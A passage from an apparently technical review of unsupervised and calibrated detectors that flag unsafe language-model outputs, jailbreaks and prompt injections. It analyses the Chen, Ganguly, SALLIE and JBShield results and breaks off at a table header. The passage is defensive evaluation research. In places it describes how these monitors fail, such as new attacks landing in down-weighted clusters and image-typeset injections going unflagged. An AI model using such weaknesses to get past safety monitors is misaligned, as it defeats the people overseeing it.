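The two papers disagree about supervision largely because they compared their detectors with different classifiers. Chen and colleagues used a probe trained on the unsafe categories in the test. Ganguly and colleagues used guard models, which are general products with their own definitions of harm. Llama Guard, for example, is built to detect hazards such as violent crime and hate speech, and an offensive post may involve none of them. They did not train a classifier on labelled examples from their benchmarks, so their results show an advantage over classifiers built for somewhat different tasks.

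Trust The Typical also scored some guard models in a way that put them at a disadvantage. It converted Llama Guard's verdicts into fixed scores, 0.9 for safe and 0.1 or less for unsafe. If a classifier scored this way wrongly flags 6% of safe texts, the only threshold that keeps the FPR below 5% flags nothing, so the metric counts every harmful text as missed. Llama Guard 3 accordingly had a miss rate of 100% on all 12 of the main toxicity and jailbreak benchmarks. Scoring it by the probability it gave to "safe" lowered its miss rate on OffensEval to 70.0%. On HarmBench, its miss rate with this scoring was 36.0%, better than Trust The Typical's 58.5%.

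On WildGuardMix, a collection of ordinary and adversarial prompts, Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if it was labeled "harmful" or marked as adversarially worded, so a guard lost points for correctly passing a harmless request in adversarial wording. Their table caption lists WildGuard, the guard model released with this dataset, among the models they outperformed, but the table has no result for it.

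Trust The Typical may also have benefited from the way it uses batches. Recall and coverage depend on the other texts in the batch, and without these two features the published error rate rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35%. Ganguly and colleagues' theory shows why this could be a problem in use. For large samples, with a batch as large as the reference set, the expected coverage at a given point is

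1 − e^(−kr)

where r is the density of safe texts there divided by the density of the batch. Take k = 5 and a region where harmful texts are 50 times as dense as safe ones. In a batch of harmful texts only, r is 0.02 and the expected coverage is 0.10. If one text in 1,000 is harmful, as might be the case in ordinary traffic, r is about 0.95 and the expected coverage is 0.99, the same as for a safe text in an all-safe batch. The feature then no longer distinguishes harmful texts from safe ones. Benchmarks supply many similar harmful texts at once, so good results on them may not carry over to a service where attacks are rare.

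The choice of encoder is another source of uncertainty. Ganguly and colleagues state that performance stayed strong when they changed encoders, but in their tests with larger encoders, the published rate on OffensEval rose from 2.0% to about 40%.

### Recognising the source instead of the harm

In nearly all of these tests, the harmful texts came from a benchmark and the safe texts from a separate collection, mostly of instructions to AI assistants. OffensEval consists of social media posts, so a detector that could tell posts from instructions would do very well on it without recognising anything offensive. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to include OffensEval's inoffensive posts among the safe test examples. They could have done the same with WildGuardMix, which has its own harmless prompts.

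This is the dataset-source confound. When safe and unsafe examples come from different places, a test can't show whether a detector is responding to harm or to where the text came from. The same confound could explain the detector's AUROC of 0.998 on prompts that violate human-resources policies. It may have learned only that questions about human resources are rare in its safe data, in which case it would also flag an employee's ordinary question about leave.

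*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) shows how easily a classifier can pick up the source of its inputs. It studies linear probes trained on language-model activations from 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. A classifier could identify which dataset an input came from with 96.6% accuracy. When the probes were tested on a dataset absent from training, their AUROC was 0.08 to 0.165 lower than in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset appears in both training and testing. Between 28% and 44% of the most important SAE features acted as shortcuts tied to the dataset. These probes were supervised, so the near-perfect results of Chen and colleagues' probe may also be partly due to the source. An unsupervised detector is more directly exposed to this problem, because an unfamiliar source is the kind of difference it is designed to detect.

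Trust The Typical mostly lost its advantage over guard models in two of Ganguly and colleagues' own tests, which took safe and harmful examples from the same source. OR-Bench contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that models often refuse by mistake. After learning from 3,500 of the harmless prompts, Trust The Typical had an AUROC of 0.934, while DuoGuard, which had not learned from them, had 0.931. Llama Guard had a lower AUROC, 0.891, but the lowest published error rate, 14.8%, compared with 22.2% for the better version of Trust The Typical.

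The other test used pairs of chatbot responses in which people had preferred one response to the other, and every method scored close to chance. Ganguly and colleagues explain that the preferred responses also contained toxic language and that the two responses in a pair were often almost identical. A rejected response is also not necessarily harmful, so this test is weak evidence about how well the methods detect harm. But the appendix lists the same collection among the sources of "safe" text in the main experiments, so any toxic passage a guard model flagged in it would have counted as a false alarm.

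Chen and colleagues controlled for the source of the text better, but not completely. Their safe data included the harmless examples from BeaverTails and ToxiGen and the language model's refusals of HarmBench attacks, so a detector could not succeed just by recognising a benchmark. But the safe data also included mathematics, code and general instructions, which are easier to separate from harmful text. Because the refusals were responses to HarmBench attacks, the detectors had probably learned from conversations that contained the same kinds of attack they were tested on.

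Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, compared safe and unsafe responses matched by prompt. A very simple detector measured how closely a response's embedding pointed in the direction of the average safe response. Across two human-labeled collections and four encoders, its AUROC ranged from 0.457 to 0.545, where 0.5 is chance. Response length alone did about as well on one collection and better on the other. A classifier that saw only the prompts was strong on the full collections but close to chance on the matched examples, which confirms that a prompt's subject can serve as a proxy for the safety of the response.

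Safe examples alone are not enough to determine this detector's direction. Suppose the average safe and unsafe embeddings point the same way, but the safe average has length 0.6 and the unsafe one 0.7. Unsafe responses will then appear more similar to the safe average, on average, than safe responses do. Subtracting the unsafe average from the safe one gave a usable direction and raised the AUROC to between 0.588 and 0.738. Between 80 and 634 labelled unsafe responses were enough for most of that improvement.

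Kadadekar does not extend the conclusion to detectors that also measure how the safe data spread, such as the Mahalanobis distance. The controlled comparison was hard even with full supervision. A linear classifier trained on labelled responses reached only 0.632 to 0.695 on BeaverTails, whereas Chen and colleagues' probe averaged at least 0.97 over three benchmarks, including BeaverTails. Their probe used the activations of the model that wrote the response, which may contain more information than a text embedding. It also did not have to separate responses to identical prompts.

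Chen and colleagues got false alarms on two unfamiliar collections of harmless text they added to their test, and used a small labelled sample to correct the problem.

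## One percent of labelled data: the ETH Zürich calibration experiment

Chen and colleagues added two collections of harmless text to their test, both of a kind absent from the detectors' safe training data. HellaSwag has 10,042 descriptions of everyday situations for a model to continue, and HH-RLHF-helpful has 43,835 requests to an AI assistant for help.

The detectors flagged much of the new harmless text. The researchers then rescaled the scores using labels for 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones, which made the detectors perform as well as a supervised probe. This is the clearest published case of calibration enabling a safety detector for language models to match a supervised one. The strength of the evidence depends on how many examples made up the 1%, what data the probe was trained on, and how closely the test data resembled the calibration data.

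### False alarms on unfamiliar text

Before calibration, a FreqMask-KM threshold that flagged 5% of the familiar safe data flagged between 12% and 92% of the new harmless text, depending on the language model. The detector's AUROC was 0.762 to 0.937 when all the safe test data was familiar, but 0.265 to 0.750 when the new text was included. On three of the six models it fell below 0.5, which means a harmless example usually scored higher than an unsafe one.

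The new text probably accounts for most of this drop. If the familiar safe examples came from the held-out fifth of the safe data, as seems likely, about 72% of the harmless test examples were from the two new collections.

Recall at the 5% threshold also fell, from 0.429 to zero on Qwen3-8B and from 0.457 to 0.137 on LLaMA3-8B. The new text can't have caused this, because the threshold depends only on familiar safe data. The earlier figures weighted the three unsafe benchmarks equally, whereas this test pooled their examples, so the larger benchmarks counted for more. Chen and colleagues don't discuss the drop, but the change in weighting may explain part of it.

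### Why one threshold does not suit every cluster

FreqMask-KM measures how far a response lies from the nearest of 50 to 200 cluster centres and compares every distance with the same threshold. This works well only if a given distance means the same thing in every cluster. On LLaMA3-8B, 98 clusters contain at least ten safe examples. In 71 of them, every safe example scores below the threshold, so the detector gives no false alarms. In another seven, it flags more than half of the safe examples.

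The clusters also differ in how well distance separates safe from unsafe responses, ranging from nearly perfect separation to none.

Calibration is so effective because unsafe responses and new harmless text gather in different clusters. Across the six models, two to nine clusters hold half of the unsafe examples, and one to three hold half of the new harmless ones. These two sets of clusters do not overlap on any model, although a single cluster can contain some of each kind. Lowering the scores where the new harmless text gathers can therefore remove most of the false alarms while missing few additional unsafe responses.

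### Fitting a line in each cluster

Chen and colleagues replace the anomaly score s(x) with

g(x) = a_c s(x) + b_c

where c is the cluster nearest to the input x. Each cluster has its own slope a_c and offset b_c. The function σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) converts the result into an estimated probability that x is unsafe. A single threshold on g then applies to every cluster.

Giving each cluster its own slope and offset can change how inputs from different clusters rank against each other, as doubling one group's scores did in the earlier toy test.

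The obvious way to find them is to run a separate logistic regression in each cluster, but many clusters contain few labelled examples and some contain none. If all the labels in a cluster are the same, the regression has no finite solution, because a larger offset always fits slightly better. The researchers therefore start with one regression on all the labelled examples together. It finds the a₀ and b₀ that minimise

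Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, a sᵢ + b) + 0.001 (a² + b²)

The label yᵢ is 1 for an unsafe example and 0 for a harmless one, and wᵢ is a weight. The logistic loss ℓ is −log σ(z) for an unsafe example and −log(1 − σ(z)) for a harmless one, where z = a sᵢ + b. Each cluster then gets the a and b that minimise

Σ_{i in c} wᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, a sᵢ + b) + λ [(a − a₀)² + (b − b₀)²]

The second term pulls the cluster's line towards the global one. A cluster without labels keeps the global line, while one with many labels can move far from it. Pulling a and b towards zero instead would erase the anomaly score in the clusters with the fewest labels. The researchers choose λ from 1, 10 and 100 by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the lines to part of the labelled sample and tests them on the rest.

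The weights compensate for uneven sampling. The sample contains 1% of the unsafe and new harmless examples but half of the familiar safe ones, which are easy to obtain. Each unsafe or new harmless example therefore gets a weight of 100, and each familiar safe one a weight of 2.

This makes the weighted sample match the benchmark, in which roughly 77% of the examples are unsafe. If only one response in 1,000 were unsafe and nothing else changed, a response with an estimated probability σ(g) of 95% would have about a 0.6% chance of being unsafe. The share of unsafe examples doesn't affect the ranking or a threshold chosen for its FPR, but an operator should not treat σ(g) as the actual probability that a response is unsafe.

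### An example with two clusters

Suppose new harmless text gathers in cluster A, where distances are large, and unsafe responses gather in cluster B, where distances are small. The table compares the raw scores with two corrections. The first divides each score by the average score of familiar safe examples in its cluster, which is 10 in A and 2 in B. The second replaces each score s with g = 0.25s − 9 in A and g = 2s − 7 in B.

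| Input | Cluster | Raw score | Divided by safe average | Calibrated g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar safe | A | 8 | 0.8 | −7 |
| Familiar safe | A | 12 | 1.2 | −6 |
| New harmless | A | 22 | 2.2 | −3.5 |
| New harmless | A | 28 | 2.8 | −2 |
| Unsafe | A | 44 | 4.4 | 2 |
| Familiar safe | B | 1 | 0.5 | −5 |
| Familiar safe | B | 3 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Unsafe | B | 4 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Unsafe | B | 5 | 2.5 | 3 |
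| AUROC | | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Both unsafe responses in cluster B have lower raw scores than every input in cluster A. Dividing each score by its cluster's safe average fixes much of this without any unsafe labels. *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) uses a similar correction for monitoring machines by sound. It sets a separate quantile for each recording domain to keep false-positive rates about equal, and supplements small domains with pooled data. Chen and colleagues did not test a correction based only on safe data, so their results do not separate the benefit of equalising the clusters' scales from that of the labels.

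The labels show that high scores in cluster A usually come from harmless text, which helps only while that remains true. If a new attack falls in cluster A with a raw score of 28, it gets g = −2, the same as a harmless request, and passes. A new kind of harmless text that falls in cluster B with a score of 5 gets g = 3, and the detector flags it.

### Clusters with a negative slope

The fitted slope a_c can be negative, because in some clusters on every model, unsafe responses lie closer to the centre than safe ones. If the safe responses score 6 and 7 and the unsafe ones 3 and 4, the line g = −2s + 10 maps the safe scores to −2 and −4 and the unsafe scores to 4 and 2.

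With a negative slope, the detector rates typical inputs as suspicious and unusual ones as safe, which is the opposite of what anomaly detection assumes. In this cluster, an input with a score of 20, far higher than any in the sample, gets g = −30. Calibration therefore makes the detector better at recognising the unsafe responses in the sample, but it then misses extreme outliers in the same cluster.

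The global slope a₀ can also be negative. On Qwen2-1.5B, the uncalibrated AUROC was 0.265, so reversing every score would raise it to 0.735 without using clusters. Very few labels are enough to show that the scores need reversing, so the uncalibrated AUROC is a weak baseline on the three models where it is below 0.5.

### Results with 1% of the labels

The next table gives the AUROC, averaged over five runs, on the test with both familiar and new harmless text. The researchers calibrated LearnedMask-LoRA and the Gaussian mixture the same way as FreqMask-KM.

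| Language model | FreqMask-KM, uncalibrated | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Gaussian mixture | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.265 | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.953 | 0.977 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.522 | 0.973 | 0.990 | 0.969 | 0.981 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.712 | 0.978 | 0.987 | 0.935 | 0.967 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.386 | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.967 | 0.975 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.969 | 0.982 | 0.985 | 0.975 |
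| Gemma-4-26B | 0.454 | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.901 | 0.953 |

The two new detectors reached 0.962 to 0.990, and the probe reached 0.953 to 0.981. LearnedMask-LoRA scored higher than the probe on all six models. FreqMask-KM scored higher on four and slightly lower on Ministral-8B and GPT-oss-20B.

The differences are larger at a fixed threshold, set here to flag 5% of the familiar safe data. Each cell below gives the recall, followed by the share of new harmless text flagged.

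| Language model | FreqMask-KM, uncalibrated | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.000 / 0.920 | 0.970 / 0.002 | 0.957 / 0.000 | 0.910 / 0.070 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.051 / 0.730 | 0.840 / 0.012 | 0.977 / 0.002 | 0.947 / 0.018 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.137 / 0.155 | 0.913 / 0.015 | 0.981 / 0.005 | 0.905 / 0.045 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.000 / 0.832 | 0.978 / 0.003 | 0.956 / 0.007 | 0.926 / 0.032 |
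| GPT-oss-20B | 0.295 / 0.123 | 0.777 / 0.041 | 0.902 / 0.007 | 0.911 / 0.017 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.004 / 0.622 | 0.681 / 0.026 | 0.837 / 0.004 | 0.800 / 0.035 |

FreqMask-KM's recall of unsafe responses was 11 to 13 percentage points lower than the probe's on Ministral-8B, GPT-oss-20B and Gemma-4-26B. On Gemma-4-26B its AUROC was higher than the probe's, so AUROC alone would have been misleading. The evidence that LearnedMask-LoRA matches supervised performance is much stronger, because its recall was higher than the probe's on five models and 0.9 percentage points lower on GPT-oss-20B.

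Both calibrated detectors flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless text, which came from HellaSwag and HH-RLHF-helpful. By design, they flagged 5% of familiar safe text, so after calibration the new text had become less likely to be flagged than the familiar text.

Per-cluster calibration does not work for every detector. After calibration, CVDD, a neural network that learns several centres, had an AUROC of 0.317 on Gemma-4-26B and flagged 83% of the new harmless text. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a raw score with essentially no information, but that is only a partial explanation, because an uninformative score should give an AUROC of about 0.5.

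### What a handful of labels can do

Chen and colleagues also varied the share of unsafe and new harmless examples they labelled, from 0.003% to 2%. Raising the share from 1% to 2% made almost no difference. At the smallest share, FreqMask-KM's AUROC ranged from 0.730 to 0.892 and LearnedMask-LoRA's from 0.645 to 0.824. That was an improvement for both detectors on every model, but neither came near the probe's lowest AUROC, 0.953.

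They describe the smallest sample as having on the order of ten labelled examples of each kind, but their dataset sizes imply about nine unsafe examples and only one or two new harmless ones. Such a small sample could help because the uncalibrated detector did so badly on this test that even a rough correction was an improvement.

When all the safe data in the test was familiar, calibrating on very few examples sometimes lowered the AUROC. There was less to correct, and an offset estimated from one or two examples could easily add more error than it removed. An operator whose traffic closely resembles the safe training data may do better to wait for more labels before calibrating.

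The weights help explain why small samples are risky. Each unsafe label counts 100 times at the 1% budget, but about 33,000 times at the smallest budget. Suppose a cluster's only labelled example is unsafe and the global line gives it a 12% probability of being unsafe. With a fixed slope and λ = 100, the strongest of the three penalties available to cross-validation, the new offset raises this probability to 17% at the 1% budget and to 97% at the smallest. The penalty is meant to protect clusters with few labels by pulling them towards the global line, but it has almost no effect when each label has so much weight. Cross-validation can't do much about this because it has no stronger penalty to choose.

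The penalty's effect also depends on the units of the score. The 5% threshold is about 19 on Gemma-4-26B and 2,094 on GPT-oss-20B, so the same change in slope shifts g at the threshold about 110 times as much on GPT-oss-20B. If the researchers did not standardise the scores first, the same λ restrains the slope much less on that model.

### How many labels is 1%?

One percent of this dataset is a lot of examples, whereas 1% of the anomalies in ADBench was usually a dozen or fewer. The following counts are approximate and again assume that the familiar safe examples came from the held-out fifth.

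| Type of example | Available | Labelled at 1% | Labelled at 0.003% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 314,000 | 3,140 | 9 |
| New harmless | 53,877 | 539 | 1 or 2 |
| Familiar safe | 41,200 | 20,600 | 20,600 |

An operator would therefore need about 3,700 labels for unsafe and unfamiliar harmless text, on top of the 20,600 safe examples. A company with a moderation team could realistically collect that many, but it is far more than a few. An operator with only 30 known examples of a new attack is much closer to the smallest budget than to the 1% budget.

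The true number is even higher, because these counts leave out the unsafe labels used to choose the detectors' settings. Calibration may make those settings matter less, but Chen and colleagues did not test calibration on detectors whose settings were chosen using safe data or the same 1% sample.

### The probe that is missing

With 3,700 labels, an operator could also train a classifier from scratch. Chen and colleagues do not report a probe trained on the calibration sample or say how many labels their supervised probe received. The experiment therefore can't show that calibration makes better use of the labels than ordinary supervised learning.

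They also do not say whether the probe was trained on any of the new harmless text. If it wasn't, the calibrated detectors had 539 relevant labels that the probe lacked. But the probe flagged only 1.7% to 7.0% of that text, so either it had been trained on similar examples, or it raised few of the false alarms that calibration was designed to fix even without them.

The calibrated detector is in effect a small supervised classifier, a logistic regression with two coefficients per cluster, or 100 to 400 in total. A linear probe on all the SAE features has more than 16,000. Having so few coefficients should help when labels are scarce, but the advantage may disappear with thousands of labels. Testing this would require training a probe on the same sample.

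Other work on probes suggests that 3,700 labels can be enough to train a good probe on some tasks. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) found that a probe came close to its best performance with 32 labels on several public safety datasets. In many such datasets, the label can be predicted from the wording alone, so they built harder ones from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that matter, such as a question about printing passable "twenty pound" notes and one about "stage money".

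On the harder data, they describe the probe's error, E = 1 − AUROC, by

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

N is the size of the language model in billions of parameters, and D is the number of labels. E(N) is the error that remains with unlimited labels, and B is a constant fitted to the data. For judging whether statements are true with the Qwen2.5 models, the researchers found B = 3,400 and E(N) = 0.15 N^(−0.22). A seven-billion-parameter model should reach an AUROC of about 0.79 with 3,140 labels and 0.90 with a million.

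The Zürich probe's AUROC of at least 0.953 suggests that its task was closer to the easy datasets. If so, a probe trained on the 1% sample might have done nearly as well as the one reported.

Such a probe could also use the abundant safe data. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on between one and 150 positive examples, which were spam or dishonest answers. With ten or fewer positives, using many negative examples instead of an equal number raised the average AUROC of their five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. They had 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for dishonesty, far fewer than the 20,600 in the Zürich sample. They acknowledge that spam is a simple concept for a language model. When they tested the spam probes on text messages instead of e-mails, the extra negatives slightly lowered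 recall at a 1% FPR.

### Calibrated and tested on the same collections

The calibration and test sets contained different examples from the same sources. In both sets, the unsafe examples came from the same three benchmarks, and the new harmless text came from HellaSwag and HH-RLHF-helpful. Chen and colleagues did not keep any of HarmBench's eight attack methods out of the calibration sample. The experiment therefore tests how well a detector handles more of what it was calibrated on, rather than the new attacks and categories of harm that motivated the unsupervised approach.

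A classifier can be much less accurate on attack types that were left out of its training data. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the text that a model processes. It was 100% accurate on a random split, but only 75.5% accurate when the test set consisted mostly of three attack types absent from training. In the random split, 70% of the test examples began with the same 50 characters as a training example, so the perfect score may partly reflect near-duplicates. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a probe's accuracy fell by 1 to 25 percentage points when the dataset it was tested on was left out of training.

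These results are for supervised classifiers. A calibrated anomaly detector could lose less, because its clusters and distances come from safe data and do not depend on which attacks are in the calibration sample. It could also lose more, if a new attack falls in a cluster where calibration has lowered the scores. Calibration can lower the scores in any cluster whose labelled examples are all harmless.

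The detector may also rely heavily on which cluster an input falls into. On LLaMA3-8B, one cluster contains 60,372 unsafe examples, almost a fifth of the total, and only 510 safe ones. Flagging everything in it would catch all of those unsafe examples and add at most about 1.2 percentage points to the overall FPR. But it would also flag every harmless response in the cluster, and these false alarms would affect only people who write about the subjects found there.

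Chen and colleagues derive how well such a rule can do if it ignores the anomaly score and simply labels each cluster safe or unsafe. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe inputs, the lowest possible error is

(1 − TV) / 2

TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between each cluster's share of the safe inputs and its share of the unsafe inputs. On the five models they give figures for, the distance between the unsafe examples and the safe training data was 0.62 to 0.73, so cluster membership alone would be 81% to 87% accurate. They caution against using the training data in this formula, since the same data shaped the clusters. After allowing for the measured difference between training and held-out safe data, the accuracy would still be at least about 72%.

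Per-cluster calibration reduces to this rule when every slope is zero. The published comparison has no detector that uses only the cluster, so it is unclear how much the anomaly score adds after calibration. If the clusters mainly reflect subject matter or the source of the text, much of the calibrated performance may come from recognising the benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues do not advocate unsupervised methods as "standalone replacements for supervised safety systems". They worry mainly that an operator troubled by false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text will loosen the threshold and let more unsafe responses through. Without calibration or a similar safeguard, they write, the results could be worse than those of a well-calibrated supervised classifier on stable data.

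## Threshold-only and full calibration in prompt-attack detectors: SALLIE and JBShield

Chen and colleagues' calibration changed how inputs ranked against each other, so their results don't show what an operator could gain by moving the threshold alone. In 2026 Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, at the software company Intuit, measured the effect of moving only the threshold in SALLIE, a detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections. An earlier detector, JBShield, needs only 30 labelled jailbreaks, but they should come from the kind of attack it has to catch.

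### SALLIE's nearest-neighbour score

SALLIE is a supervised detector that stores the activations of 19,706 malicious inputs and 44,222 harmless ones. Its developers used another 5,389 malicious inputs for validation. SALLIE is useful here because they separated the effect of the threshold from that of the other settings.

The detector works with language models that accept images as well as text. The model processes a new input once, and SALLIE reads the activations at the input's last token (a word or part of a word) in a range L of consecutive layers. At each layer, it finds the k stored examples with the most similar activations. In the usual form of this method, the layer's score is the share of those neighbours that are malicious. SALLIE averages the scores over the layers:

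s(x) = (1/|L|) Σ_{ℓ∈L} m_ℓ(x)/k

Here m_ℓ(x) is the number of malicious neighbours at layer ℓ. If k = 3 and four layers have 3, 2, 1 and 3 malicious neighbours, the score is 9/12, or 0.75. A threshold of 0.70 flags this input, but a threshold of 0.90 does not.

Besides the threshold, the designer has to choose k, the range of layers, and how far to compress the activations before comparing them. Azov and colleagues considered 175 combinations of these three settings, separately for text and images, and compared three regimes:

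- With shared settings, every model gets the same combination and the same threshold. The researchers chose these using two development models, Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5.
- With threshold-only calibration, each model keeps the shared combination but gets its own threshold.
- With full calibration, each model gets its own combination and its own threshold.

In all three, they looked for the lowest miss rate on validation data with an FPR of at most 0.1%.

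### What F1 measures

Azov and colleagues compared the regimes by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of harmless inputs flagged, and FN the number of attacks missed. Unlike AUROC, F1 changes when the threshold moves. It also depends on how common attacks are in the test. Attacks were the majority in both tests, with 913 attacks and 600 harmless inputs for text, and 646 and 460 for images. An F1 therefore means little without the FPR, since a detector that flagged everything would score 0.75 on text and 0.74 on images. PIShield, an earlier prompt-injection detector, scored 0.75 on the text test while flagging nearly every harmless text.

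| Model | Input | F1, shared | F1, threshold only | F1, full | FPR, threshold only | FPR, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | Text | 0.62 | 0.79 | – | 2.3% | – |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Images | 0.68 | 0.98 | – | 0.7% | – |
| Gemma-3 | Text | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 4.3% | 6.0% |
| Gemma-3 | Images | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5 | Text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | Images | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0% | 10.7% |
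| SmolVLM2 | Text | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| SmolVLM2 | Images | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.2% | 0% |

### What the threshold contributed

Gemma-4-E2B gives the cleanest result because it was not used to choose the shared settings. Recalibration lowered its threshold from 0.70 to 0.589 on text and from 0.90 to 0.613 on images. Changing only these thresholds raised the F1 for text by 0.17, to 0.79, and the F1 for images by 0.30, to 0.98.

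Lowering the thresholds raised SALLIE's recall from about 45% to 67% on text attacks and from about 52% to 96% on image attacks. We inferred the earlier recall from the old F1 scores. Lowering a threshold never removes false alarms, so the old thresholds caused at most as many as the new ones, which caused 14 on text and three on images. SALLIE therefore already ranked the images very well, but the shared threshold was too high for this model.

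The shared threshold was too high partly because it had to keep false alarms within the limit on both development models. For images, Gemma-3 needed a threshold of 0.899 and Phi-3.5 only 0.682, so the shared value of 0.90 suited Gemma-3 but was far too strict for Phi-3.5. Giving each model its own threshold left Gemma-3's F1 on images unchanged and raised Phi-3.5's from 0.50 to 0.99. On text, Phi-3.5 needed the higher threshold, and only Gemma-3 improved. These gains show mainly that the same score means different things on different models.

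Threshold-only calibration doesn't need labelled attacks. The best threshold under a limit on the FPR is the lowest one that respects the limit, and safe examples are enough to find it. The malicious validation examples matter only for comparing combinations of the other settings. SALLIE reverses the arrangement in most of the earlier experiments, where safe data supplied the score and labelled outliers adjusted it. Its score depends on thousands of labelled attacks, which an operator has to run through each new model to produce the stored activations, but the operator can set the threshold with safe examples.

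Recalibrating once per model also differs from tuning a threshold on each test dataset, which *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) describes as a common weakness in published evaluations of prompt-attack detectors.

### What the other settings contributed

Full calibration clearly helped in two cases. On images with Gemma-3, it cut the miss rate from 45.5% to 29.3% without any false alarms. On text with Phi-3.5, it cut the miss rate from 42.1% to 34.3% at the same FPR. Lowering the threshold with the shared combination might also have caught more attacks, but the FPR limit on the validation data kept the researchers from lowering it further. They do not report how many false alarms a lower threshold would have caused on the test data.

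In other cases the extra search did not improve the detector or made it worse. On images with Phi-3.5, the fully calibrated detector caught all 646 attacks, 16 more than with threshold-only calibration, but it flagged 49 of the 460 harmless images instead of none. On one small collection of harmless images it flagged 37%. The chosen combination had nevertheless met the 0.1% limit on the validation data. As in Shafaei and colleagues' image tests, more freedom to fit the validation data led to worse results on data from other sources.

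SmolVLM2's results are harder to interpret. Its F1 fell with its own thresholds because they were higher than the shared ones. On text, no threshold met the FPR limit in validation, so the researchers used the one with the fewest false alarms. The shared threshold's higher F1 of 0.68 probably came with many more false alarms, which F1 penalises only lightly when most of the test inputs are attacks.

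Averages over attacks also obscure a complete failure. With full calibration on Gemma-3, SALLIE missed all 140 prompt injections from the Astra collection, which the researchers had typeset as images, but only 1% of another collection of image injections. On Phi-3.5 it caught every attack in both. No stored example presented text the way Astra did, so whether SALLIE recognised an unfamiliar format depended on the model and its settings.

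### Realized false-positive rates

The FPR on test data exceeded the 0.1% target in six of the eight threshold-only results and four of the six fully calibrated ones. Some of the excess may be chance, since a single false alarm among 460 images is already a rate of 0.2%. The results with no false alarms don't prove that the detector met the target either, because Azov and colleagues calculate that zero false alarms among 460 images is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.8%.

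The detector raised 36 false alarms among 600 texts on Gemma-3, where the target allows fewer than one. That is too many to be chance, and probably happened because the safe validation data differed from the safe test data. About 98% of the 14,292 harmless validation texts were multiple-choice exam questions, whereas the test consisted of reading-comprehension questions, general instructions and hotel reviews. The fully calibrated detector flagged 11% of the instructions, 7% of the reading questions and none of the reviews. The image threshold had a different weakness: it was set using 1,000 harmless images with only one false alarm allowed, so a couple of unusual pictures could determine it.

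Other detectors in the comparison did much worse with thresholds chosen by the same rule. The FPR on text was 77% for EEG-Defender and close to 100% for PIShield. Tehabsim and colleagues also found that thresholds set on curated harmless prompts often fail on real users' prompts. A conformal guarantee would not have covered that change in prompts either.

GPT-4.1 Mini was more accurate than SALLIE in the test, although it is a general-purpose model that the researchers simply asked whether each input was an attack. It had an F1 of 0.93 on text and images together, compared with 0.87 for the best version of SALLIE, and it raised almost no false alarms.

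### How JBShield uses 90 prompts

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses far fewer labels. It calibrates a detector for each type of jailbreak with 30 benign prompts, 30 jailbreaks and 30 undisguised harmful requests that a model would normally refuse.

The method rests on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. It looks for two concepts, a toxic one that separates harmful prompts from benign ones and a jailbreak one that separates jailbreaks from plain harmful prompts. Calibration has three steps:

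1. JBShield pairs harmful prompts with benign ones at random and finds the layer where their activations at the last token are least alike. It chooses a second layer by comparing jailbreaks with harmful prompts.
2. At the first layer, it subtracts the activations of each benign prompt from those of its harmful partner. This gives 30 lists of differences. A singular value decomposition then finds the single direction that best accounts for them, the toxic direction v_t. Differences between jailbreaks and harmful prompts at the second layer give the jailbreak direction v_j.
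3. It scores the calibration prompts and sets a threshold for each concept where TPR minus FPR is greatest.

For a new prompt x, the two scores are cosine similarities, which measure how closely two directions agree regardless of length:

s_t = cos(e(x) − μ_benign, v_t)  and  s_j = cos(e(x) − μ_harmful, v_j)

Here e(x) is the prompt's activations at the relevant layer, and each μ is the average of these activations over the benign or harmful calibration prompts. If e(x) differs from the benign average by (4, 3) and the toxic direction is (1, 0), then s_t is 0.8. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds. A plain harmful request should have a high toxic score and a low jailbreak score, so JBShield lets it through and relies on the model to refuse it.

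JBShield uses its labels to choose the layers, define the scores and set the thresholds, so it is a small supervised detector. The published tests do not separate what each use contributes. With 30 negative examples, the measured FPR can change only in steps of 3.3 percentage points, which is far too coarse for a target such as 0.1%. Using the same prompts to fit a direction and set its threshold also probably makes the separation look better than it would on new prompts.

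### Nine attacks and five models

Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield against nine attacks on five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the models, and then the results on Mistral-7B with 10, 30 and 50 calibration prompts of each kind.

| Attack | How it alters the request | F1, five models | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
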